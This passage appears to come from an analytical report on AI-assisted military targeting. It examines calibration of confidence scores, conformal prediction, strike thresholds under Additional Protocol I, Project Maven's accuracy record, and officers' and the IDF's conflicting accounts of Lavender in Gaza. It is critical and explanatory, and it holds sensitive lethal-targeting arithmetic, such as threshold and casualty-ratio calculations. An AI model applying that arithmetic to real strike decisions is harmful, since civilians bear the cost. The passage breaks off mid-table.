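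Designers could instead use separate scores for separate questions. Leila's file might show a 99 per cent chance that the phone is hers, a 92 per cent match with members' records, and "no data" for her role and current activity. The "no data" entries may be the most useful part, because the commander can see from them what nobody has checked. If staff then combine the scores into one, those gaps are hidden again.

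Investigators could measure how often high-scoring people turn out not to be lawful targets, if they could establish who those people were. But this would not settle whether a force may kill someone because they fit a pattern, or which definition of a fighter it should use.

### Who feels answerable

Dorsey fears that commanders will endorse recommendations they cannot trace or understand. If an engineer chooses the features, an analyst confirms the score and a commander approves the list, each can believe that somebody else made the real decision. Viveros Álvarez adds that after civilians die, a military can avoid accountability by saying it believed the system was reliable. Legal responsibility is different from feeling responsible, and researchers could study the feeling by varying how much of a decision each participant controls.

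The ICRC's *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), a post on its law and policy blog, argues that emotion has a place in military decisions because moral reasoning and self-control depend on it. The post disagrees with people who blame emotions for erratic behaviour and welcome machines for lacking them, and argues that AI should only supplement human decisions.

Part of this case is a prediction about behaviour, which evidence could support or refute. Another part is moral. Even if scoring halved civilian deaths, a critic could still object that Leila died because of a statistical profile and that nobody had considered her as a person.

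Supporters can fairly reply that close human attention did not save Ahmadi, the Kabul aid worker, whose killers had watched his car for eight hours. If a scoring system would have saved other people like him, refusing to use it on principle also leads to deaths. Someone who cares chiefly about the number of deaths should accept the system once there is good evidence that it reduces them. For someone who thinks that killing requires a person's own considered judgement, that evidence can justify using software as an aid but not letting it make the decision.

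### Calculating proportionality

Critics such as Dorsey object most to using a model to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Maathuis and Chockalingam (2023), in *Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, built such a model as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked factors in which the probability of each factor depends on the ones that feed into it. The user enters what is known about a planned attack, and the network estimates how likely the attack is to be proportional or disproportional. The researchers demonstrated it on three cases. They accept that the assessment is subjective and that the commander is responsible for it. A related paper, *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* (2023), adds a version that reports degrees of proportionality.

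Suppose planners think an attack has a 60 per cent chance of killing few civilians, a 30 per cent chance of a medium toll and a 10 per cent chance of a high one. If the model's rules accept only a low toll for this target, the model gives a 60 per cent probability that the attack is proportional. If the experts who wrote the rules decide that a medium toll is acceptable too, the probability rises to 90 per cent, although nothing at the target has changed. The probability reflects doubt about how many people will die, while the experts decided how many deaths are too many when they wrote the rules.

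The rules are clearest in a later model, from *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (Maathuis, 2026). It describes every attack with four inputs. Civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage are each rated low, medium or high, and the fourth input is whether the attack damages civilian objects. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, and expert rules label each one proportional or disproportional. Maathuis then trained two learning programs to reproduce the labels, with ten points added for a correct answer and ten deducted for a wrong one.

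One program reached 100 per cent accuracy and the other about 44 per cent, worse than a coin toss. The perfect score means only that the program had learned the experts' table, and a printed copy of the table would have given the same answers. It does not show whether the experts were right, or whether staff could tell before a real attack that the death toll would be medium.

The table also depends on what counts as harm. Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026) uses 54 combinations of the same inputs. When only physical injury is counted, 34 are proportional and 20 are not. Counting psychological harm as well changes the split to 30 and 24. Both versions can be inspected, but someone has to make the moral and legal choice between them before the model is run.

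Civilian deaths and military advantage also have no common unit. Noll (2013) observes in *Analogy at War* that proportionality presupposes a third element to which both can be related. The expert table serves as that element in these models, so they apply an exchange rate between lives and advantage without a justification for it. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), which presents another model for weighing harm against advantage, raises a related problem. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, and it is unclear how a commander should use a weighting that is hard to explain.

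Testing has been limited. *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment*, which deals with cyber operations, evaluated its model using only two cases and a focus group of four experts.

Dorsey also argues that software will always lack the flexibility to deal with context, partly because studies show that language models miss subtle meanings. This is the weakest part of the article, since predictions about what AI will never do have often been wrong. The legal argument doesn't depend on it, because the law would still assign the judgement to the commander even if a program understood context perfectly.

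The best defence of these models is that people can challenge a written rule in a way they can't challenge a commander's private intuition. Dorsey wants forces to estimate civilian harm before an attack and compare it with the actual harm afterwards, using the same measures. A force could therefore let software estimate deaths and injuries, which investigators can check later, and require the commander to explain in writing why the expected harm is or isn't excessive. Dorsey would still worry that the estimate anchors the commander's judgement. Researchers could test this by showing the estimate to some commanders before they write their reasons and to others only afterwards.

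## Whether a confidence score reflects the real chance of error

Flags and audits both depend on how well the confidence scores predict the software's mistakes. The way a classifier calculates its scores doesn't ensure that they predict these mistakes well.

### From a picture to a percentage

Most image classifiers are neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal settings during training until their answers match labelled examples. For each image, the network calculates one number per possible label. A standard formula called softmax turns these numbers into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each number, then dividing each result by the sum of the results.

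Suppose a network is given an image of a vehicle and calculates 4 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus". The softmax function converts these numbers into confidence scores of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A second network calculates numbers twice as large for every image, so for this one it produces 8, 4 and 2, and its confidence score for "tank" is 98 per cent. The two networks always give the same label, so they are right equally often, and their confidence scores can't both match how often they are right.

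Training tends to push a network's confidence scores up, because the usual training measure still improves as scores rise from 98 per cent towards 100, even once the network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly. Networks trained this way are often overconfident about new pictures.

The percentages also have to add up to 100, whatever is in the picture. In the German submarine study, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, the classifier could assign images only to the 20 most common classes in a database of fighting ships, so it had to divide its score for the whaling ship among them. Its top score was only 28 per cent, but it could have given "patrol boat" 95 per cent if the whaler had looked more like one.

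### Measuring the gap

To check calibration, analysts need many cases whose true answers they know. They sort the cases into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share the software got right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in a bin and N is the total. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 detections.

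| Score range | Cases | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 70 to 90 | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 90 to 100 | 500 | 96% | 84% | 12 points | 6 points |

The expected calibration error is 10 percentage points. A commander who took the scores literally would expect 20 mistakes among the 500 highest-scoring cases, but there are 80.

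A system can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If a tenth of the candidates are civilians and the software gives everyone a score of 90, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide whom to review. An average can also hide a local problem. Cases scored 90 could be right 95 per cent of the time in the desert and 80 per cent in towns, and if two-thirds of the cases came from the desert, the overall figure would still be 90 per cent.

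### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by the same amount before applying softmax. Dividing 8, 4 and 2 by two brings the 98 per cent score back to 84. Engineers choose the divisor that gives the best fit on labelled cases they kept out of training. The correction brings the scores closer to the real chance that a label is correct, but the software makes as many mistakes as before because the same label always comes first.

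Calibration works if the cases used for fitting resemble the ones the software later classifies. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) points out that researchers long tested most new methods only on data from the same source as the fitting data. Armies can expect the country, season or camera to differ from those in the fitting data, and the enemy to adapt.

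The test closest to military surveillance is *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examined large models that interpret satellite images. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on clear images, but it didn't help on images with cloud at the third severity level. On those cloudy images, models pretrained on images of the Earth had an average ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it, so their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of about 40 percentage points in both cases. The average ECE of general-purpose models went from 0.241 to 0.251.

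Two alternatives did somewhat better. Averaging several separately trained networks partly reduced the error on cloudy images but multiplied the computation required. Replacing the last stage of the model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method designed to give less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, made the model the least overconfident under changed conditions and about as accurate, but worsened its calibration on clear images. The researchers did not test whether retraining the whole model on the new task, including its main body, might help.

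Methods designed for changed conditions have improved calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes networks trained on photographs and then tested on sketches. Without correction, their calibration errors were above 55 per cent. The new method often brought these below 15 per cent. In an easier test on cartoons, it reached 7.6 per cent with one network, compared with 16.2 per cent for an established method.

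That method addresses "covariate shift", in which the pictures change but the same features still indicate the same label, as when a tank is photographed in snow. Scores for people can also fail when fighters learn that changing phones attracts attention and stop doing it. Phone changes then become a weaker sign of membership, and a correction for covariate shift doesn't account for that.

### Prediction sets

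Software can also list every label it can't rule out, instead of giving one label with a score. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they include the true label at a chosen rate. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts with labelled cases not used in training.

For each of these cases, engineers measure how badly the true label fits the software's output. A simple measure, written s(x, y) for case x and label y, is 100 minus the score the software gave that label. They then choose a tolerable miss rate α, sort the misfits from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off τ. For a new case, the software keeps every label whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off:

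C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ τ}

With 99 labelled cases and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest misfit. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within the cut-off. In general, if there are no ties:

1 − α ≤ probability that the set contains the true label ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1)

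The method's main attraction is that this holds even for a badly calibrated network, though a poor network tends to produce longer lists. The method requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases could be shuffled together without changing the statistics.

A natural rule is to flag any case with more than one label in its set. Under this rule, whether the whaling ship is flagged depends on the cut-off. If τ were 85, a label would need a score of at least 15 per cent to stay, so "training ship" (28 per cent) and "patrol boat" (20 per cent) would both stay and the officer would get a flag. If τ were 75, only "training ship" would stay and the officer would get no flag. If τ were 70, the set would be empty, which ought to trigger a flag too. None of these sets could contain the right answer, because the software had no class for whalers.

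*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows the rule's results on three selected pictures of real emergencies. An obvious fire got a single label. A traffic accident that looked like a fire because of the lighting got both "fire" and "traffic collision", and the researchers recommend sending cases like this to human experts. Three selected pictures aren't enough to tell how often the rule gave a picture a single, wrong label.

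The guarantee is also only an average across all candidates, so the error rate for civilians can be much higher when they are a small minority. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are real targets. The sets could include the true label for 855 of the targets (95 per cent) but only 45 of the 100 civilians. Overall coverage would meet the 90 per cent guarantee, yet the software would have ruled out "civilian" for 55 civilians. Engineers can calculate a separate cut-off for each class, but they need enough confirmed examples of civilians to do so.

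*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found this weakness in practice. Coverage met the target on familiar images, though not for every class, and fell short when the images or the mix of classes changed. In the invented case above, coverage would drop from 90 to 70 per cent if half the candidates were civilians. In the medical study, recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new source restored the guarantee. A hospital can label 1,000 tissue images far more easily than an army can establish who 1,000 people in a new war zone are.

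Finding objects in a scene is harder than labelling a cropped picture. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that the method then has to cover the position of the box around each object as well as its label. A set of labels does not help if the software never drew a box around a person.

### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 are fighters. A system finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the civilians as fighters. The second column shows the result if it wrongly marks 5 per cent of the civilians instead.

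| | 1% of civilians wrongly marked | 5% of civilians wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters marked | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Civilians marked | 9,700 | 48,500 |
| Total marked | 36,700 | 75,500 |
| Civilians as a share of those marked | 26% | 64% |
| Share of all residents classified correctly | 98.7% | 94.9% |

Both systems are "90 per cent accurate" in the sense that they find 90 per cent of the fighters. A vendor could also call the second one 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies about that share of residents correctly, even though nearly two in three of the people it marks as fighters are civilians. A program that marked nobody would classify 97 per cent of residents correctly.

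For someone on the list, the relevant figure is the share of marked people who really are fighters. For that share to reach 90 per cent while the system still finds 27,000 fighters, it could wrongly mark no more than 3,000 civilians, or about 0.3 per cent of civilians. The 10 per cent error rate reported for Lavender also appears to be a share of the people marked.

The base rate also affects calibration. Suppose the army moves the first system to a territory of the same size with only 3,000 fighters, and its error rates stay the same. It now marks 2,700 fighters and 9,970 civilians, so the chance that a marked person is a fighter falls from 74 per cent to 21 per cent. If the screen still shows 74 per cent, the score is far too high.

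An army can correct for this if it knows the new base rate. It usually has an estimate of enemy strength, but the estimate is uncertain and may cover the whole country when the analyst needs a figure for one district.

### Maven's record

The best-known accuracy figures for a military system come from Katrina Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, models had a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review does not date the comparison or define success.

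Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) instead reports the lowest accuracy in desert like that of western Iraq, where it can drop below 30 per cent, but cites no test or date. The models did better on Afghanistan's dry ground, so how closely a place resembles the training footage probably matters more than the type of terrain.

Accuracy figures from the project's first months appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the first algorithm, sent to the Middle East in December 2017, identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy after a week of combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in Somalia, where it also began work in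 2017.

The footage was different, which may explain the gap. The two figures may also measure different things. If a video shows 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and trees, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

Software with that many false alarms can still help. Kraus recounts that during a raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. These examples support using the software to look for bystanders, as CNA proposed, but they don't support trusting it when it labels something an "enemy vehicle".

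In Ukraine the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The team tried more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022 and kept about two dozen. Long after deployment, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, or 4,000 over a 20-by-20-kilometre area. Analysts presumably rejected most of them, but the figure does not include the number of correct detections over the same area.

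The Kyiv Independent reported Bloomberg's view that the technology was improving but still needed a lot of work. In one comparison, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time.

Newer figures are hard to find. The models have probably improved a great deal since, so 30 or 60 per cent is not a reliable estimate of Maven's accuracy today. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over production of Maven's computer-vision models in 2022. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists matching or exceeding human detection and classification as a goal. In September 2024, NGA (2024) announced a pilot scheme to accredit such models by evaluating how developers build and test them. MeriTalk reported that by 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one of them in Maven,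 and had introduced a standard "model card" for describing each model. Accreditation may well improve testing, but outsiders can't judge the result without the error rates.

All these figures concern the recognition models, which CSIS distinguishes from the platform that displays their output. The platform's large language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. A pattern built on false detections could look convincing, and a commander couldn't work out how often that happens from the accuracy of the original detections.

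The published figures also measure only accuracy or false alarms, and none shows whether detections scored at 90 per cent were right 90 per cent of the time. A model that is right only 30 per cent of the time in the jungle is dangerous if its scores stay at 90 per cent, but fairly safe if they also fall to 30 per cent.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Testing before a war can't establish whether a confidence score reflects the real chance of error, because some failures appear only in use. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines a drone that misidentifies civilians as targets when a local clothing pattern appears at one particular angle. The testers had included traditional dress but not that angle. Kwik proposes that units report such failures quickly and that commanders change how they use the system, so that other platoons don't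 repeat the accident.

Correcting the scores requires knowing who was actually a fighter, and armies find this out for a very unrepresentative selection of people. If a man scores 60 and the army leaves him alone, nobody may ever learn whether he was a fighter. The army mainly investigates people it has struck, most of whom had high scores. It can't use those cases to fill in the rows for low scores in a calibration table, or to find out whether a different threshold would have been better.

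High scores are also hard to check, particularly if the army records dead men as fighters unless someone proves otherwise. Suppose it strikes 300 people with an average score of 97, and 45 of them are civilians, so 85 per cent of the classifications are correct. If families or investigators prove that nine were civilians, and the army records the other 36 as fighters, its files will show 291 correct classifications out of 300, or 97 per cent, and the scores will appear perfectly calibrated. If engineers then train the next version on those files, it will learn to classify people like the 36 as fighters.

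Even a well-documented strike can be impossible to enter in such a table. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

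Maven correctly identified a vehicle, so an auditor checking object labels would record a success. The auditor would have to choose between Barakat's account and the military's to judge whether the target was also correct.

Records may also fail to link a death to the software. After US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a senior official said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson told Airwars there was no indication that AI was involved, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was among those the official had described.

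Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. Without the original score, an investigator can establish that a civilian died but can't use the case to check calibration. Even with the score, Al-Rawi's death might not be evidence of a classification error, because the strike hit a parked car a few metres away that could have been a correctly identified target.

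### Errors that score low and errors that score high

Software gives low scores when the evidence is weak or conflicting and high scores when the evidence fits a learned pattern, even if that evidence is false or the pattern doesn't apply.

| Source of error | Likely score | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or partly hidden object | Usually low | A flag and a better picture |
| Object that resembles two known types | Low, because the score is divided | A flag and a closer look |
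| Object or terrain missing from the training data | Low or high | A check on how far the new data differ from the training data |
| Civilian whose phone records look like a fighter's | High | Evidence of what the person actually does |
| Phone registered to the wrong person | High, if the owner's records fit | Independent confirmation of who is carrying it |
| Building whose use has changed | High, if the score relies on the old record | Recent images or local knowledge |

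The last of these has more to do with record-keeping than recognition. A US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and The Decoder reports a finding that an analyst's note about changes at the site had been missed.

Better calibration only partly helps with high-scoring errors. In the invented test of 1,000 detections, a force could lower the scores of the top 500 cases but still couldn't tell which 80 of them were mistakes, because the software has no information that separates those 80 from the rest.

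In that test, flagging every score below 90 would catch 180 of the 260 errors, or 69 per cent. To find the kinds of error this misses, a force could also send a random sample of high-scoring cases for full review. If reviewers examined 50 of the top 500 and recognised every mistake, they would find about eight, compared with the two expected from the scores. Reviewing these cases before any strike would also provide outcomes that don't depend on who was killed.

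## Where the threshold is set and how many targets it produces

If scores are well calibrated, a man scored 85 has a 15 per cent chance of being a civilian. A commander still has to decide whether that chance is too high to kill him, and how many other deaths to accept in doing so. Supporters of the third position on target scoring think these decisions affect civilians more than the quality of the scores does.

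In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary written for the London defence think tank RUSI about nine months into the war, Noah Sylvia argues that with good software, a high threshold would reduce deaths from misidentification, while a low one "could result in an effectively indiscriminate campaign". Sylvia thinks decades of surveillance had given Israel intelligence on Gaza about as complete as any army could hope for, and that machine learning could have combined it into more accurate judgements than analysts reach alone. Sylvia concludes that Israel used its software to find more targets faster, and that the blame for any failure of accuracy lies "solely on human choices".

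Discussing the war in Iran, Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that armed forces deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Larry Lewis, whose work at CNA underlies much of the case for protective software, told the magazine that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

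A bad score can do a lot of damage even under a careful policy, though the policy may matter more. Feldstein also argued that because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can easily cause "outsized problems". A misleading feature in a scoring program can distort thousands of files at once, whereas an analyst who misreads a file endangers one household.

### What a threshold implies

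Let p be the probability that a candidate is a fighter, V the value of striking a fighter, and C the cost of wrongly killing a civilian, measured in the same units. If nobody else is at risk, a strike does more good than harm on average only when:

p × V > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

p > C ÷ (C + V)

If wrongly killing a civilian counts nine times as much as striking a fighter, the threshold for a strike is a 0.9 probability that the target is a fighter, or 9 ÷ (9 + 1). The threshold rises as civilian deaths are given more weight.

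| Cost of wrongly killing a civilian, relative to the value of striking a fighter | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |

The calculation also works backwards from the threshold. A force that strikes everyone scored 80 or more is acting as if a wrongful death were at most four times as bad as a successful strike is good, even if nobody in the force has said so. Engineers can use test data to estimate p but not C.

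The threshold applies to each candidate, and a list can be 90 per cent accurate overall while including many people whose probability of being a target is well below 90 per cent. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, 800 had a 97 per cent probability of being targets and 200 had a 62 per cent probability, so 900 of the 1,000 were real targets. A commander who accepts the nine-to-one weighting still shouldn't strike the 200, who include about 124 fighters and 76 civilians. Under that weighting, 76 civilian deaths count as much as 684 successful strikes. Not striking this group reduces the number of civilians struck from 100 to 24.

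Schmitt and Schauss give a fuller version of this comparison in their article on uncertainty in targeting. They multiply the value of the attacker's intended effect by the chance of achieving it, and compare the result with the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. The chance of achieving the effect depends partly on whether the target's death would make a difference. If an armed group can easily replace a dead fighter, so that killing him achieves only half the desired effect, the nine-to-one threshold rises from 90 to about 95 per cent.

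In Schmitt and Schauss's approach, a more valuable target justifies more doubt. Taken literally, if killing a senior commander were worth as much as killing 100 ordinary fighters and a civilian still counted as nine, an attacker could strike someone with only an 8.3 per cent chance of being that commander. Schmitt and Schauss do not propose this, and they hold that speculation is never enough for an attack.

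The law professor Adil Haque argues that however valuable a target is, the evidence that he is lawful to attack must clearly outweigh the evidence that he isn't. Above that minimum, Haque wants the required certainty to rise steeply as the target's value falls, because mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. Some minimum seems necessary, if only because a commander eager to strike can exaggerate a target's importance more easily than the evidence of who he is.

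### How much doubt the law allows

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilians. Article 57(2) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the treaty, but Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which binds even states that haven't joined.

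Read literally, Article 50(1) would forbid an attack if there were any doubt about whether the target was a civilian. The treaty's negotiators, who met between 1974 and 1977, never settled how much doubt they meant. According to Schmitt and Schauss, they rejected an Australian proposal to presume that people were civilians until their status was "otherwise established". They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal to lift the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to think someone was about to commit a hostile act.

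Britain later took the position that only "substantial doubt" protects a person, and that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Under ICRC guidance, the required certainty depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. Geoffrey Corn, the lawyer who defended casualty cut-off values, borrows standards from the American law of police searches. He would require only reasonable suspicion for conventional enemy forces, probable cause for objects that normally serve civilians, and a preponderance of evidence, which usually means "more likely than not", for civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting. A commander who sets the threshold for killing just above 50 per cent gives a wrongful death about the same weight as a successful strike.

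In 2013, the White House adopted a much stricter policy for US counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required "near certainty" about the target's identity and "near certainty" that non-combatants would not be harmed, so even a perfect classification score could have met only the first requirement. The White House did not define "near certainty" as a percentage. Because the standard was policy, a later administration could relax it without changing any law, as happened in Somalia.

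Setting the threshold in law would let outsiders criticise it and prevent an officer from quietly lowering it when targets were scarce. But a legal minimum score of 90 would mean little unless the scores were well calibrated, and a force could comply by switching to a program that gives higher scores. The same minimum would also have to apply to both a man who seems about to fire on a convoy and an accountant asleep at home.

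A fixed minimum could also weaken the duty to verify. Suppose a candidate scores 92 and an hour of drone surveillance would probably establish who he is. If the force has a drone free and the target will stay where he is, Article 57 requires it to carry out the surveillance, however far the score exceeds the minimum.

Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and so compulsory, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage. The benefit depends on how often the system is wrong. If 200 of 1,000 candidate targets are civilians, a check that halves the errors keeps 100 civilians off the list, but if only ten are civilians, the same check spares five. Wolf's first precaution is therefore to measure the error rate. A force that never measured it has no good basis for claiming that a further check wasn't worth the delay. Wolf also warns that if the error rate is extremely high and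 operators don't correct it, the attacks may be indiscriminate, and no military advantage can justify indiscriminate attacks.

The law could let each force choose its own threshold but require it to record the threshold, the measured error rate, the name of the person who chose the threshold and every later change. An investigator could then ask a commander to justify striking at 80 instead of 95. The treaty doesn't mention such records, but a force probably couldn't carry out Wolf's version of the duty without them.

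### Lavender in the officers' account

Most of the public detail about Lavender comes from Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a *+972* investigation for which Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is an archived copy of the investigation.

In their account, the army changed its policy before it used the software widely. It had previously applied the category "human target", meaning someone it could kill at home with civilians around, only to senior commanders. Officers spent a long time on each case, checking the evidence against the man and finding out where he lived. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of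 thousands, mostly junior men whom Israel had not routinely tracked, and analysts could not investigate that many people by hand.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then authorised officers to adopt the program's lists automatically. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to confirm that the person was a man, and reviewed dozens a day. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Automation bias may explain some of this haste, but by the officers' account the procedure required no further checks.

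At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. A 10 per cent error rate would mean that 3,700 of them were not members of the military wing. If the sample behind that rate contained 300 people, chance alone would give a likely range of about 2,400 to 5,000. These would be people wrongly marked, not people killed, because the army did not strike everyone on the list.

The sample also reflected the threshold in use at the time, and officers kept moving it. On days without enough high-scoring targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Superiors shouted at the officers to bring them more targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, which made the program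 more likely to mistake civilians for fighters.

When a force lowers its threshold, it adds people who are less likely to be combatants than those already on the list. Suppose a list has 27,000 people, 10 per cent of them civilians, and a lower threshold adds another 10,000, of whom 40 per cent are civilians. The number of civilians rises from 2,700 to 6,700, and the error rate from 10 to 18 per cent. An officer relying on a sample checked before the change would still believe that the list was 90 per cent accurate.

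The army could bomb the wrong man even when the score was correct. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, whom the army then bombed at home. The check for a male voice would not catch these mistakes.

According to two of the officers, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. On several occasions it authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. B. recalled the army lowering the limit for junior militants to five after the first week, which made it very hard to attack family homes, and then raising it again. In the US campaign against Islamic State, General Peter Gersten needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Three of the Israeli officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save more expensive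 ones, and so destroyed the whole house.

Some of the officers defended the program. One of them, B., trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is reasonable, since anger could well have made human judgement worse in those weeks. But the report gives an accuracy figure only for Lavender, and no comparable figure for analysts working by hand.

The officers also disagree about timing. One of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save munitions. But by the report's chronology, the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. If both are right, much of the bombing happened before the approval, and Lavender was less important than the report suggests. Another officer remembered the list expanding later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

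### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF) denies most of this. In a June 2024 statement, updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups (IDF, 2024). The IDF says that being in the database is never enough to make someone a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The Gospel, which the IDF calls Habsora, suggests objects for analysts to investigate. The IDF argues that both tools make errors less likely, and says it requires a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for every strike.

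Fortune (2024) reported that *+972* shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian. Replying to the newspaper, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database". It also said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

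The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because written rules may require an independent investigation while officers under pressure check only for a male voice. But they contradict each other on whether Lavender rated people and whether the army gave officers a fixed number of permissible deaths.

Abraham has some evidence besides the interviews that the army uses AI to identify militants. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a program that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the officer said, adding that people made the final decisions. The army had used that program in Gaza in May 2021. The lecture doesn't prove that the program was Lavender or show how the army used it in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that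 the army doesn't use AI for this purpose.

Sylvia, in a commentary for RUSI, calls the facts contentious and says that nobody can fully judge them unless the IDF gives access to its systems. The documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's abbreviation for civilians expected to die in a strike, added more testimony in September 2026. In it, Israeli military personnel describe night bombings of Palestinians who were with their families, according to Anadolu's *İsrail'in Gazze'de sivilleri toplu halde bombalayan gizli bir sistem kullandığı belirtildi*. The army rejected the film's claims, according to The Times of Israel's *Daily Briefing Sept. 14* (2026). Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not an independent check on the earlier report. Logs of the scores, thresholds and review times would be much better evidence than further interviews.

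### Wrong targets and permitted deaths

If the officers' account is roughly right, most of the civilians who died in these strikes were killed in attacks on correctly identified targets. One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. The table applies that example to 1,000 strikes on homes, with a 10 per cent misidentification rate.

| | Civilians struck by misidentification | Other civilians killed | Total |
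|---|---|---|---|
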